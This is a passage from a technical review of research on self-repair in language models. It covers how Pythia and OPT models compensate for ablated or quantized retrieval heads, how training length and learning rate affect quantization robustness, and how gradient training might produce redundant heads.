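The step comes where Pythia's layout changes from 384 heads in 24 layers to 1,024 heads in 32. The 1B model has the fewest heads and layers of the six, and it restores the most. When the models are ordered by number of heads instead of parameters, the 1B model is no longer an exception, and the share restored never rises from one layout to the next. Ordering them by number of layers works equally well, so the effects of the two can't be separated using these six models. The results don't support the idea that a model needs many separate heads to repair itself, since the 1B model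 should then have done badly.

Even the largest model still strongly favors the right name after the damage. At 12B, the average logit difference on the calibration prompts was 4.32, and a loss of 0.58 lowers it to 3.74. At that difference, the right name is about 42 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with about 75 times before the damage.

The complete repair in the smaller models may also be specific to this task. Rushing and Nanda found that, on ordinary text, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B usually restored only part of what a single head contributed.

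### Less copy suppression to release

The largest contribution at 410M comes from copy-suppression heads. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what these heads do by studying head (10,7) of GPT-2 small. When the model is predicting a word that already appears in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, and the head suppresses that prediction, making "war" more likely. When the researchers replaced everything the head does except this suppression with an average, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

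A copy-suppression head contributes to self-repair when it is suppressing a correct prediction, as in the IOI task. Without the name-movers, the head attends to "Mary" less and subtracts less from its logit. McDougall and colleagues found that two copy-suppression heads supplied 39% of the repair in GPT-2 small after the loss of the name-movers. Backup heads instead attend to the name more once the name-movers are gone, and raise its logit.

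*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports an even larger role for head (10,7) when an experimenter gradually changes the signal of two name-movers. The head responded seven times as strongly as the next most responsive head.

In Pythia-410M, the release of copy suppression accounts for about two thirds of all the repair. This conflicts with the finding of Tigges and colleagues that Pythia's copy-suppression heads mostly push down the wrong name, which would leave them nothing to release. They studied individual heads most closely in the 160M model, which Gupta and colleagues didn't test. The role of these heads may differ between sizes, or the two groups may have selected different heads.

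How much these heads can release depends on how much they lower the logit difference in the intact model, which Gupta and colleagues call standing suppression. A head that lowers the difference by 0.1 can restore at most 0.1, unless it starts to support the right name. They find less standing suppression in the larger models and attribute the smaller release to it.

That can account for part of the difference between 410M and 12B, where release falls from 0.583 to 0.076. It doesn't account for the drop in repair between 1.4B and 2.8B, because release rises there, from almost nothing to 0.167. That drop comes entirely from the attention response, which falls from 0.754 to 0.093.

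### More heads respond, with less net effect

The attention response is the sum of the changes in all surviving heads except the copy-suppression heads. A small total could mean that hardly any heads respond, or that many respond but their changes partly cancel.

To find out, Gupta and colleagues used the calibration prompts to pick the smallest set of heads that supplied 90% of the positive part of the response. They then repeated the ablation on the new prompts, but at the position where the model gives its answer, they fixed the outputs of these backup heads to their values in the intact model. Everything after those heads could still change. This is the same test that Gong and colleagues ran on GPT-2 small, applied at six sizes. In another condition, Gupta and colleagues also fixed the outputs of the two copy-suppression heads.

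| Model | Backup heads | Share of all heads | Harm, free to respond | Harm, backup heads held | Harm, both groups held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | 2.3% | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 1 | 0.8% | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 14 | 3.6% | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 1.9% | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 3.1% | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 34 | 2.4% | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

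The number of backup heads rises from 9 at 410M to 34 at 12B, so by this count the larger models have more redundancy. The share of all heads that are backup heads, calculated in the table, does not clearly rise. Like the retrieval heads, the backup heads seem to increase mainly because larger models have more heads overall.

The backup heads protect the prediction at every size. At 12B, holding the 34 heads fixed adds about 0.30 logits of harm (95% interval 0.23 to 0.37), although the net attention response is only 0.07. This may be because other heads respond in the wrong direction. If the 34 backup heads added 0.50 logits and the remaining heads lost 0.43, the net response would be 0.07, but holding the 34 fixed would do far more than 0.07 logits of damage. Gupta and colleagues propose this kind of cancellation but haven't tested it. The two figures also measure somewhat different things,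 since holding a head fixed affects every component that reads its output.

Models lose more logits when their backup heads can't respond to the damage, but the added loss has no consistent relation to model size. It is 0.15 logits at 410M, 0.10 at 1B, 0.38 at 1.4B, 0.84 at 2.8B, 0.11 at 6.9B and 0.30 at 12B. The 2.8B model, which has 19 backup heads, has the largest added loss even though its net attention response is only 0.09.

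At 1B, a single head supplies at least 90% of the positive response. Since the net response is 1.106 logits, this head must add about one logit after the damage, yet preventing this adds only 0.10 logits of harm. The copy-suppression heads probably make up the difference. Holding those heads fixed too raised the harm to 0.815 logits, slightly more than the deficit of 0.795. The two groups therefore seem able to compensate for each other. Gong and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, where removing the name-movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

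At 1B, release is slightly below zero while the backup head is working, because that head has already restored the prediction that the suppression heads react to. A better measure of the suppression heads' capacity is the extra harm from holding them fixed when the backup heads are also held fixed. Subtraction gives 0.65 logits at 410M, 0.94 at 1B, 0.11 at 1.4B, 0.45 at 2.8B, 0.23 at 6.9B and 0.14 at 12B. Apart from the 1.4B model, the smaller models have more suppression to release, as Gupta and colleagues argue.

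In the three largest models, the harm with both groups held is clearly greater than the deficit. The excess is breakage, which occurs because later components relied on output from the ablated heads. Some of the repair in the larger models therefore offsets damage that isn't included in the deficit.

Total damage can also be defined as the harm with both groups held. By this measure, the responses prevent 73% of the damage at 2.8B, 38% at 6.9B and 43% at 12B, and slightly over 100% in the three smaller models. The difference between small and large models remains, but the 2.8B model looks much closer to the smaller ones. This measure probably overstates how much damage the responses prevent in all six models, because the experimenters held only the heads that respond helpfully and left the harmful responses free.

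The backup heads apparently respond to changes elsewhere in the network, not simply to the absence of the retrieval heads' output from their own input. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed that output from the input to selected later heads, while every other component still received it. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less. The backup heads, which had contributed more after the full ablation, changed very little or contributed slightly less. McDougall and colleagues had found a related difference in GPT-2 small. When they removed the part of the name-movers' output that directly raises the right name's score, most backup heads responded much as before.

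It is therefore hard to predict how well a backup head will work from its connection to the heads it backs up. In a larger model, the signal that triggers a backup response may pass through more components, some of which also respond to the damage. This might contribute to the weaker net response, but nobody has traced these routes at several model sizes.

### Other models and other kinds of damage

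Results for copy suppression are similar in OPT, Meta's model family. Gupta and colleagues compared four sizes from 125M to 6.7B at a deficit of 0.5 logits, reached by interpolating between ablations of different strength. The share of the deficit left after release rose with size. At 6.7B it was slightly more than the whole deficit, so the suppression heads were suppressing the right answer slightly more than before. This comparison excludes the backup response, and OPT-6.7B still repaired a substantial amount when they removed its retrieval heads one group after another.

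They also damaged the retrieval heads by rounding their weights. Four-bit quantization, in the version they used, replaces each weight with one of 15 evenly spaced values. It makes a model smaller to store, and unlike ablation it leaves the heads running, only less precisely. The experimenters quantized as many retrieval heads as it took to bring the deficit closest to 0.5 logits, then measured the share that reached the output:

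| Family | Smallest model | H / D | Largest model | H / D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M | 0.55 | 12B | 0.91 |
| OPT | 125M | 0.41 | 6.7B | 0.98 |

The largest models again restored a smaller share, and the OPT result makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to Pythia's layout. The comparison is slightly uneven because two Pythia models, 1.4B and 2.8B, couldn't reach the target at four bits. The shares at the intermediate Pythia sizes also rose and fell with no steady trend.

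Pythia-410M restored more than the whole deficit after ablation but only 45% of it after quantization. Quantization weakens a head and also adds errors to its output, and later components may handle a distorted signal worse than a missing one. The percentage a model restores after ablation therefore isn't a good estimate of how much it would restore after other kinds of damage, even when the deficit is similar.

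The results for pruning are mixed. Gupta and colleagues zeroed half the heads in each model, but never a copy-suppression head. They searched up to 200,000 random selections for three that included as many of the top ten retrieval heads as possible. After these "unlucky" selections, repair was positive on average at every size and decreased as the models got larger. After ordinary random selections, repair varied around zero and had no consistent relation to size.

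Pruning on this scale removes many of the heads that would have repaired the damage, and the size of the deficit varied across models. This pruning is therefore a much weaker test of self-repair than the matched ablation, though it does resemble compressing a whole model.

### Suppression during training

If repair depends on copy suppression, it may change during training as the suppression heads develop. Gupta and colleagues measured standing suppression at ten checkpoints in each of the 410M, 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models. They left out the intermediate checkpoints of the 2.8B and 12B models because they couldn't determine which weights those files contained.

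They compared suppression with what they call overshoot. One can apply the final normalization and the output matrix to the residual stream after any layer, a method known as the logit lens, and read off the logit difference as it stands at that depth. In some models it peaks before the last layer and then declines:

overshoot = highest average logit difference at any layer − average logit difference at the last layer

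The fully trained models from 410M to 2.8B overshoot, while in the 6.9B and 12B models the difference is highest at the last layer. Gupta and colleagues report that overshoot and standing suppression developed together during training. They suggest that larger models overshoot less and need less suppression to correct it, so they have less suppression to release after damage.

The final models fit this only loosely. The 1B and 1.4B models overshoot, but their release is about zero. At 1B, the single backup head may be masking the suppression heads' capacity. At 1.4B, release stays small even with the backup heads held fixed, so overshoot evidently doesn't guarantee this kind of reserve.

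Overshoot also depends on how one measures it. If the right name's logit rises from 12 at an intermediate layer to 15 at the end, while the wrong name's rises from 5 to 10, the difference falls from 7 to 5 even though the model has raised the right name. When Gupta and colleagues compared the right name with the average of all the other words in the vocabulary, the average score peaked at the last layer in all six models. Part of the apparent decline also came from recomputing the divisor at every layer. Overshoot therefore describes the gap between two competing names and doesn't show that the middle layers were overconfident in general.

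The checkpoint study tracked how copy suppression, one ingredient of self-repair, changed during training, but it didn't ablate anything. It therefore doesn't show whether, as training went on, the models recovered a larger or smaller share of what an ablation removes. Copy-suppression heads can strengthen without increasing that share, since the heads they oppose may strengthen at the same time. The matched ablation has only been run on finished models.

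*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that, for a time during training, Pythia models do worse than chance on prompts with a repeated name. In the 160M, 410M and 1B models, it attributes this dip to copying developing before suppression. The first MLP layer contributes to the dip at five sizes, where replacing its output with the output from a prompt without the repetition improved the prediction at the dip's lowest point.

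This suggests that models only become able to repair damage by reducing suppression after some training. But the suppression here acts mainly on the repeated name, which is the wrong answer in the IOI task. The paper therefore provides little evidence about when heads that suppress the right answer become able to compensate for damage by suppressing it less.

### Where the comparison is weakest

The main results come from one task, with sentences built from 30 templates. That task, retrieving a name, is unusually well suited to finding copy suppression because the right answer always appears earlier in the text. In a task such as subject-verb agreement, the model has to produce a verb it hasn't just read, so this source of repair would be largely absent and the comparison between sizes could give a different result.

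The choice of copy-suppression heads is somewhat arbitrary. Gupta and colleagues scored each head on how consistently its weights made it attend to a predicted word and lower that word's logit. Only one head at 410M passed their cutoff of 0.5, but they counted at least two heads per model, which gave them the two highest-scoring heads at each size. A mislabelled head would shift some of the repair between R and B, but it wouldn't change the deficit or the output harm of a given ablation. The share restored is therefore more reliable than its division into parts.

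Matching the average deficit doesn't match the damage on each prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* places ablations on a scale where 1 is a head's normal signal, 0 is a signal with no information about which name is right, and −1 is the signal for the other name. Ablation puts a head at a different point on this scale for each pair of sentences. Mean-ablating two name-movers in GPT-2 small put one of them outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of the pairs and the other on 8%. Zero ablation has the same problem, and it may push heads outside their normal range more often in some Pythia models than in others.

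The intervals Gupta and colleagues report describe variation between prompts. Each size has only one training run, so the intervals don't show how much the results would vary from one run to another. That variation could be large, as it was for the size of the agreement circuit across ten runs of Pythia-410M. A repair that depends on a single head, as it does in the 1B model, might well be missing from another run. The low figures for the three largest models are more convincing because they agree with one another and quantization gives a similar contrast. The work is a preprint from November 2026, though, and no other group seems to have repeated the comparison.

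Finally, these models differ in training per parameter as well as size. Biderman and colleagues trained them all on the same amount of text, which comes to about 730 tokens per parameter for the 410M model and only 25 for the 12B model. If more training per parameter builds up self-repair, the smaller models would restore a larger share for that reason alone, and a 12B model trained on as many tokens per parameter as the 410M model might restore much more than 32%.

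## Pruning and quantization across model size and training length

The smaller Pythia models were trained on far more text per parameter than the larger ones, which may be why they repaired more of the damage to their retrieval heads. But models trained for longer mostly tolerate compression of the whole network less well, which suggests that long training doesn't make networks better at absorbing damage in general. Rounding a model's weights tends to do more harm the longer the model has trained, although some of this effect comes from the way the learning rate falls during training. When models of different sizes are trained on the same text, the larger ones are harmed less. Neither trend is direct evidence about self-repair, because a network can tolerate compression without any part of it responding to the damage.

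### How compression damages a model

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero or switches off whole units such as attention heads. Layer removal skips entire layers. Quantization, which Gupta and colleagues applied to retrieval heads, rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart at 4 bits, so a weight of 0.31 becomes 0.3, an error of 0.01. At 3 bits, the values are about 0.2 apart, and the same weight becomes 0.4, an error of 0.09.

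Most of the experiments below use GPTQ, a quantization method that runs sample text through the model and rounds the weights so that each layer's output changes as little as possible. The rounding errors in individual weights then partly cancel.

The harm also depends on how sharply the loss rises around the trained weights. Near a minimum of the loss, an error of size δ in a given direction has roughly this effect:

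rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × δ²

If the curvature doubles, the same rounding error does twice the harm, even if every component still has the same backups as before.

### Quantizing Pythia at successive checkpoints

Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, quantized 20 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, from 160M to 12B. They stopped at step 98,000, after about 206 billion tokens, because the models probably start seeing the same text again after that. They rounded the weights to 2, 3 and 4 bits and measured how much the loss rose on 1,000 web texts. With D for the number of tokens read, N for the number of non-embedding parameters and P for the number of bits, their fit is

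rise in loss = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

Doubling the training text multiplies the rise in loss by 1.44, while doubling the parameters divides it by 1.17. Ouyang and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of the unquantized models, so we can compare two checkpoints both before and after quantization. The table compares two Pythia-1B checkpoints, using values calculated from the two formulas.

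| Pythia-1B | Step 20,000 | Step 98,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 42 billion | 206 billion |
| Loss before quantization | 3.18 | 3.08 |
| Rise at 4 bits | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Loss at 4 bits | 3.21 | 3.15 |
| Rise at 3 bits | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Loss at 3 bits | 3.33 | 3.42 |

Training on five times as much text lowers the loss by 0.10. The model keeps more than half of this gain at 4 bits, but at 3 bits it is worse than it was at step 20,000, because the harm from rounding has grown by more than the model has improved. A rise of 0.34 in loss means the probability of the correct token typically falls to about 71% of what it was.

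These numbers come from fitted curves, and the exponent for text is approximate. The group's separate forecasts for 3-bit and 4-bit models imply a value closer to 0.65. The direction of the trend is more certain, because it also appeared with two other quantization methods and on a second set of test texts.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that rounding does less harm early in training because the weights are still changing a lot between checkpoints, and a network that keeps working through those changes has to be fairly insensitive to small errors. Later the weights hardly move, and rounding pushes them outside the range they have recently occupied. The group illustrated this with a sample of weights but didn't test whether it was the cause.

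### Separate runs on different amounts of text

Two checkpoints from one run differ in more than the amount of text, because only the later one is close to the end of its training schedule. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, avoided this by training a separate model for each amount of text. Their models had between 30 million and 220 million parameters and read between 1.5 and 26 billion tokens. After quantization with GPTQ, they fitted

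rise in loss = constant × (D^0.5068 / N^0.3439) × e^(−P/γ)

where γ is another fitted constant. The exponent for text is close to the one from the Pythia checkpoints. For the 30M model, going from 1.5 to 26 billion tokens multiplies the rise by 4.2. If both models read the same text, the rise in the 220M model is about half that in the 30M model.

Kumar and colleagues also found that training a heavily trained model on more text could make it worse after quantization, as in the 3-bit column of the Pythia comparison. The same pattern held when they rounded each weight to its nearest permitted value, so it doesn't depend on GPTQ. But the models used for this fit were all smaller than the Pythia models in which Gupta and colleagues measured self-repair.

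### The learning rate as a rival explanation

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and it usually falls during training. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that this fall accounts for much of the change in quantization robustness that the earlier studies attributed to the amount of training text.

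Models whose learning rate stays constant for most of training and drops only at the end make it possible to separate the effect of training length from that of the falling learning rate. One such model is SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens. Its quantization error, measured as the percentage increase in loss, climbed early in training, stayed roughly level through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and then jumped as the rate fell. In OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the error grew gradually while the learning rate fell slowly, and much faster when it fell steeply. However, OLMo 2 also switches to different training text for the steep part, so the faster growth may not be due to the learning rate alone.

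In a cleaner experiment of their own, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160M model on up to 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. At several points, starting at 12 billion tokens, they copied the model and finished training the copy with a falling learning rate. All the finished copies had comparable quantization error. Under the exponent that Ouyang and colleagues fitted, the error should have roughly tripled between the shortest and the longest run.

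They also repeated part of the experiment by Kumar and colleagues. With the original cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate over the whole run, the error grew noticeably with the amount of text. With a constant rate and a late drop, the error grew more slowly in a 70M model and stayed about the same in a 160M model, and the models could also reach a lower loss. Kumar and colleagues had checked whether the schedule mattered by replacing the cosine curve with a straight line in their 30M model. But a linear schedule also lowers the rate throughout the run, so this check couldn't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the amount of text.

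So the amount of training text seems to matter less than the two fitted laws imply, but it probably still matters. The error increased slightly even while the learning rate was constant, and it grew with the amount of text in the 70M model, which had the most training per parameter. The largest model in these controlled runs had only 160M parameters, so they don't show how much the amount of text matters in models with billions of parameters.

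The Pythia checkpoints can't separate the effect of more training text from the effect of a lower learning rate, because Pythia's learning rate falls for most of the run. The same problem affects any experiment that ablates components at successive Pythia checkpoints. For example, removing the main agreement neurons mostly did more damage late in training, and increased sensitivity from a lower learning rate could be part of the reason.

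Averaging weights can also make a finished model less sensitive to quantization without further training. The released OLMo 2 models from 7B upward average the weights of several versions that went through the final training phase separately. The averaged models had less quantization error than any of the versions averaged. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that keeping the learning rate higher reduced the error, other things being equal. They link both effects to flatter minima, an explanation that doesn't require spare components. In the curvature formula, a flatter minimum means less harm from the same rounding error.

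### Larger models at the same amount of text

Both fitted laws predict a smaller rise in loss for larger models when all the models are trained on the same text, as the Pythia models were. But developers often train larger models on more text. In both laws the exponent for text is larger than the one for model size, so if text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the rise in loss is greater for larger models.

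| Change | Pythia checkpoints | Separate small runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the parameters, same text | rise × 0.59 | rise × 0.45 |
| 10 times the parameters and 10 times the text | rise × 1.99 | rise × 1.46 |

Whether Pythia-12B has a smaller or larger fitted rise than Pythia-410M depends on this choice. With the same text, the rise for the 12B model is a little under half that for the 410M model. With the same number of tokens per parameter, it would be about three times that for the 410M model. This second figure is a considerable extrapolation, since the 12B model would have to be trained on about 37 times as much text as the 410M model. It also assumes that the exponent for text would stay the same under a different learning-rate schedule, which is doubtful after the 160M experiment.

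The learning rate is less likely to explain the size trend in Pythia itself. Biderman and colleagues trained the larger models with lower learning rates, which tends to make a model more sensitive to rounding, yet the larger models were less sensitive. This may still be because they received less training per parameter.

### Removing heads and layers

Pruning experiments give less support to the idea that larger models tolerate more damage. When Gupta and colleagues removed half the heads in each Pythia model, repair consistently decreased with size only when that half included many of the most important retrieval heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also reports that less targeted removals led to less repair at every size.

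Removing half of a model's heads can make the repair score negative, even if other heads compensate for part of the lost direct effect. The removed heads will include many that affect the answer only through later heads. Losing them harms the output without adding to the deficit, which counts only direct effects, so the repair score falls.

Removing a layer often leaves a model's prediction unchanged. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, cite a 2024 study by Lad and colleagues in which models kept 72% to 95% of their predictions after a middle layer was removed or middle layers were swapped. Without measurements of the remaining layers, an unchanged prediction could mean that they compensated or that the removed layer had contributed little. The prediction also stays the same whenever the predicted token keeps its lead over the others, even if that lead becomes much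 smaller.

Comparing model sizes by removing one layer from each requires a correction for depth, because one layer is a sixth of Pythia-70M's layers but only a thirty-sixth of Pythia-12B's. If every layer contributed equally and none responded to damage, the 70M model would lose about 17% of the total contribution and the 12B model less than 3%. The larger model would then look more robust without any self-repair. Removing the same fraction of layers from each model would be fairer, though the removed layers could still differ in importance.

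Garg and Beck's own experiments test recovery from corrupted input text, such as prompts with deleted or misspelled words. The model's components all stay intact, so this isn't self-repair in the sense used here. Garg and Beck tested models from 1 to 32 billion parameters but don't report a trend with size.

### How a larger model can lose less and repair less

The larger Pythia models tolerate quantization better on average text, yet they repaired a smaller share of the damage to one retrieval circuit. These findings are compatible because the harm that reaches the output has two factors:

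output harm = deficit × (1 − share restored)

A larger model can have a smaller deficit and also restore a smaller share of it. When Gupta and colleagues quantized only retrieval heads, 55% of the deficit reached the output at 410M and 91% at 12B. If the same rounding method removed 1 logit of direct effect from the smaller model and 0.4 from the larger one, the output harm would be 0.55 logits in the smaller model and 0.36 in the larger. The larger model would be harmed less even though it restored only 9% of its deficit.

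These two deficits are made up, but real ones can differ too. In the 1.4B and 2.8B models, even the most damaging settings, with 40 and 170 heads quantized, fell short of the 0.5-logit target. The same intervention therefore doesn't damage every model equally, and a small change in the output may mean that the intervention did little damage inside the model.

Pruning can raise the loss only slightly because the removed weights were unused. Rounding can have a similarly small effect when weights matter but don't need to be precise. The rise in loss alone can't distinguish either case from self-repair, in which the network loses a great deal of direct effect but restores nearly all of it.

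The loss is also an average over all kinds of text. If damage to name retrieval raises the loss by 1 on one token in 200, the average rises by only 0.005. Improvements on other tokens can hide even greater damage. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Duan quantized Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits. The model became slightly better at predicting text on average, but 18.7% of the active features (patterns in its activations identified by a separate tool) deteriorated.

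Even on the sentences that depend on the damaged circuit, the loss can hide a weak repair. In the matched ablation, Pythia-12B's logit difference fell from about 4.32 to 3.74, and the model had restored only a third of the deficit. If one considers just the two names, the loss is

loss = log (1 + e^(−logit difference))

The loss rises by only 0.01, from about 0.013 to 0.023, because the right name is still far ahead. If the difference had started at 1 and fallen by the same 0.58, the loss would have risen by about 0.19. A model that starts with a large lead can therefore sustain a lot of unrepaired damage before its loss changes much.

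This removes the contradiction but doesn't show how much each reason contributes. Ouyang and colleagues quantized whole networks and measured the loss on web text, while Gupta and colleagues damaged chosen heads and measured one logit difference. To connect the two, one could quantize each whole Pythia model and record the retrieval deficit, the share restored and the average loss in the same runs.

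### Attention outputs that become easier to predict

Sensitivity to rounding suggests that long training leaves a network with less redundancy. In *Learning to Forget Attention*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) report evidence that seems to suggest the opposite. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch and found that, as training went on, the output of its attention layers became easier to predict without running attention.

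| Training step | Predictability | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 4.21 |
| 50,000 | 0.67 | 3.54 |
| 100,000 | 0.71 | 3.31 |
| 300,000 | 0.72 | 3.18 |

Nearly all of the increase came in the first third of the run. In OpenAI's released models, predictability was 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). Shihab and colleagues call this measure redundancy and conclude that much of attention's computation is wasted.

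Their measure uses a linear probe, a simple linear function fitted to predict the attention output at a position from the model's hidden state at that position just before attention:

predictability = 1 − (length of the prediction error / length of the actual output)

A score of 1 means a perfect prediction. At 0.72, the error is 28% as long as the output itself.

The model may need the attention layer even when the score is high. For example, if a head attends only to the current position, its output is close to a linear function of the hidden state there, so the probe predicts it almost perfectly. But the probe isn't part of the network, so if no other component performs the head's calculation, removing the head removes the result.

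The score can also be high because the output hardly varies. Suppose every output is the same vector of length 9 plus an unpredictable part of length 1 at right angles to it. A probe that learns only the constant part scores 0.89, even though it predicts nothing that distinguishes one text from another. Predictability could therefore rise during training because the constant part grows.

Shihab and colleagues also say that 88% of attention operations retrieve information that was already predictable. That number is the average of 0.84 and 0.92, so it seems to be a degree of predictability, not a share of operations. Only 34% of individual heads scored above 0.8, and 25% scored below 0.5.

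The size comparison is also weak, since it covers only two models. The paper's own 124M model finished at 0.72, while OpenAI's model of the same size scored 0.84. This 0.12 gap is larger than the 0.08 gap between GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, so differences in training could easily account for the apparent effect of size.

An ablation could show whether the predictable outputs are redundant. One run would replace an attention layer's output with the probe's prediction, and another would replace it with the layer's average output over many texts. If the prediction preserves performance but the average does not, the layer is doing something simple that the network still needs. If the average also preserves performance, either the layer contributed little information or the rest of the network compensated for its loss. Measuring how later components respond would distinguish between these two explanations.

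## Why gradient training might produce spare and compensating parts

Training adjusts a network while all its parts are working, so it isn't obvious why the finished network should cope with a missing one. A toy model from McGrath and colleagues makes the difficulty concrete:

output = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the value the network should produce, x is what an early part supplies, and f is what a later part adds after reading both. In the intact network, x always equals u and the later part adds nothing. If x went missing, the later part could supply u, or it could still add nothing. Both behaviors give the same training loss, because x never goes missing during training.

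In most proposed explanations, redundancy or self-repair is therefore a side effect of something else that lowers the loss. Researchers have directly tested only one of these explanations by changing how a model trains. That test concerned redundancy, and the explanation was that several heads learn the same job in parallel. Researchers have also tested dropout this way, but only indirectly. The evidence for overshoot correction is correlational, as is most of the evidence for training noise. The evidence for iterative inference comes from experiments on models that were already trained.

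### Dropout

Dropout is an obvious possible cause because it sets a random share of the network's features to zero on every training pass (10% in GPT-2). At that rate, a fact that depends on one feature is unavailable on one pass in ten, while a fact with two independent copies is unavailable on only one in a hundred. Because features go missing during training, dropout also favors later parts that react when one is missing.

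Dropout encourages spare copies for as long as it is switched on, so longer training should preserve them, and larger models have more room for them. But the copies may not protect against ablation, because dropout removes scattered features while an ablation removes a whole head or layer.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backup heads they found in GPT-2 small. But self-repair doesn't require dropout. McGrath and colleagues point out that the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model was trained without it, and that model still restored about 70% of the lost direct effect in its middle layers.

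Testing whether dropout adds to self-repair requires models that differ only in dropout. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained such versions of Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and BERT, which fills in masked words. They didn't measure self-repair, but they tested how easily they could change facts stored in the BERT models.

MEND, one of the editing methods Liu and colleagues used, turns the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. With enough training, the model without dropout was easier to edit this way. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, which would make the fact harder to change.

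This is weak evidence of redundancy. The difference was slight, and a second method, which edits the model's internal representations, showed no clear difference. The models without dropout also predicted text better, which may be why they were easier to edit.

A direct test may not need new training runs, because Liu and colleagues released their pretrained models. One could ablate the name-mover heads in Pythia models trained with and without dropout and compare what share of the lost performance each model recovers. The runs that used dropout only for the first 35% of training could show whether spare parts survive once training no longer rewards them.

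Dropout might reduce one source of self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic cancellation between neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Phi, and they tentatively connect this to the dropout that both designs apply after attention and MLP blocks. This is plausible because a layer that cancels part of the previous layer's output does harm whenever dropout has already removed that part. But these two families also differ from the other five in ways besides dropout. If dropout encourages backups and discourages cancellation, it could either increase or decrease measured self-repair overall.

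*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that self-repair increases during fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that dropout was responsible either, because the extra training or the narrow data could also have caused the increase.

### Several heads learning the same job

Redundancy can also arise without pressure to tolerate damage. When several heads could reduce the same error, the gradient updates all of them, and each may learn part of the computation. Training may produce one strong head or several useful ones, depending on how the weights combine and on their initial values.

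Suppose that two paths contribute a and b to an output whose target is 1. Training minimises ½(1 − a − b)², starting from a = 0.10 and b = 0.01. The gradient is the same for both paths, so each update adds the same amount to each. Both contributions grow until they add up to 1, at a = 0.545 and b = 0.455, still 0.09 apart.

If each path's contribution is instead the product of two equal weights, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight in its path, so the stronger path grows faster. With very small updates (gradient flow), the ratio between the two contributions stays at 10 to 1, and they end at 0.909 and 0.091.

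| Form of each path | Start | End | Output after losing the stronger path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single weight | 0.10 and 0.01 | 0.545 and 0.455 | 0.455 |
| A product of two equal weights | 0.10 and 0.01 | 0.909 and 0.091 | 0.091 |

Both networks fit the target perfectly, and nothing in either calculation rewards a network for still working after losing a path. Yet without its main path, one network keeps 45% of its output and the other keeps 9%. Self-repair is zero in both because the remaining path doesn't change.

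An attention head resembles the second network more than the first, because its output depends on several weight matrices multiplied together. A small early lead could therefore result in one head performing most of a task, while heads that start nearly equal would share it.

This account predicts more redundancy in models with more heads. If ten paths started equal, each would end at 0.1, and losing one would remove a tenth of the output. It doesn't predict a steady increase with training time, because the sharing happens while the model learns the task. Afterwards, every split that adds up to 1 has the same loss, so other training pressures can shift the split without harming performance. This may partly explain component swapping.

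Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested parallel learning in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each input showed pictures of two handwritten characters with arbitrary labels, then a third picture of one of those characters, which the model had to label. The labels changed from one input to the next, so the model had to find the matching picture and copy its label, which is what an induction head does.

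Singh and colleagues trained the model without dropout, yet all eight heads in its second layer showed some induction behaviour. The model reached 99.99% accuracy, and removing any head except the strongest made almost no difference. The strongest head scored about 98% on its own, and the other seven together scored about the same.

Singh and colleagues then retrained the model from the same starting weights with only one of the eight second-layer heads active throughout, and repeated this for each head. Every head learned the task almost perfectly by itself, but the full model learned it sooner. The two-path illustration may explain the difference, because the sum of two single-weight paths that receive the same gradient approaches the target twice as fast as one path would. Extra heads can speed up training even if the finished model doesn't need them.

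The head that learned fastest when trained alone was also the strongest in the full model, so Singh and colleagues suggest that heads may be racing to reduce the loss. But the second-strongest head was one of the slower learners when trained alone, so a head's starting point doesn't explain everything, and the heads must affect one another's learning.

These experiments are the best evidence that ordinary training can produce redundancy without rewarding fault tolerance. They provide little evidence about self-repair, because all eight heads run in parallel in the last layer, where none can respond to the loss of another. They also cover only a very small model and one task. Comparing one active head with eight shows that spare heads speed up learning, but not how redundancy changes as whole models get larger.

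### Noise during training

Training is noisy even without dropout, because each update uses a small sample of text. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that updates occasionally break a component, creating a "natural dropout" that favors networks that tolerate failures. For example, another part might learn to do what the broken component did, and if the component later recovered, the network would have a spare.

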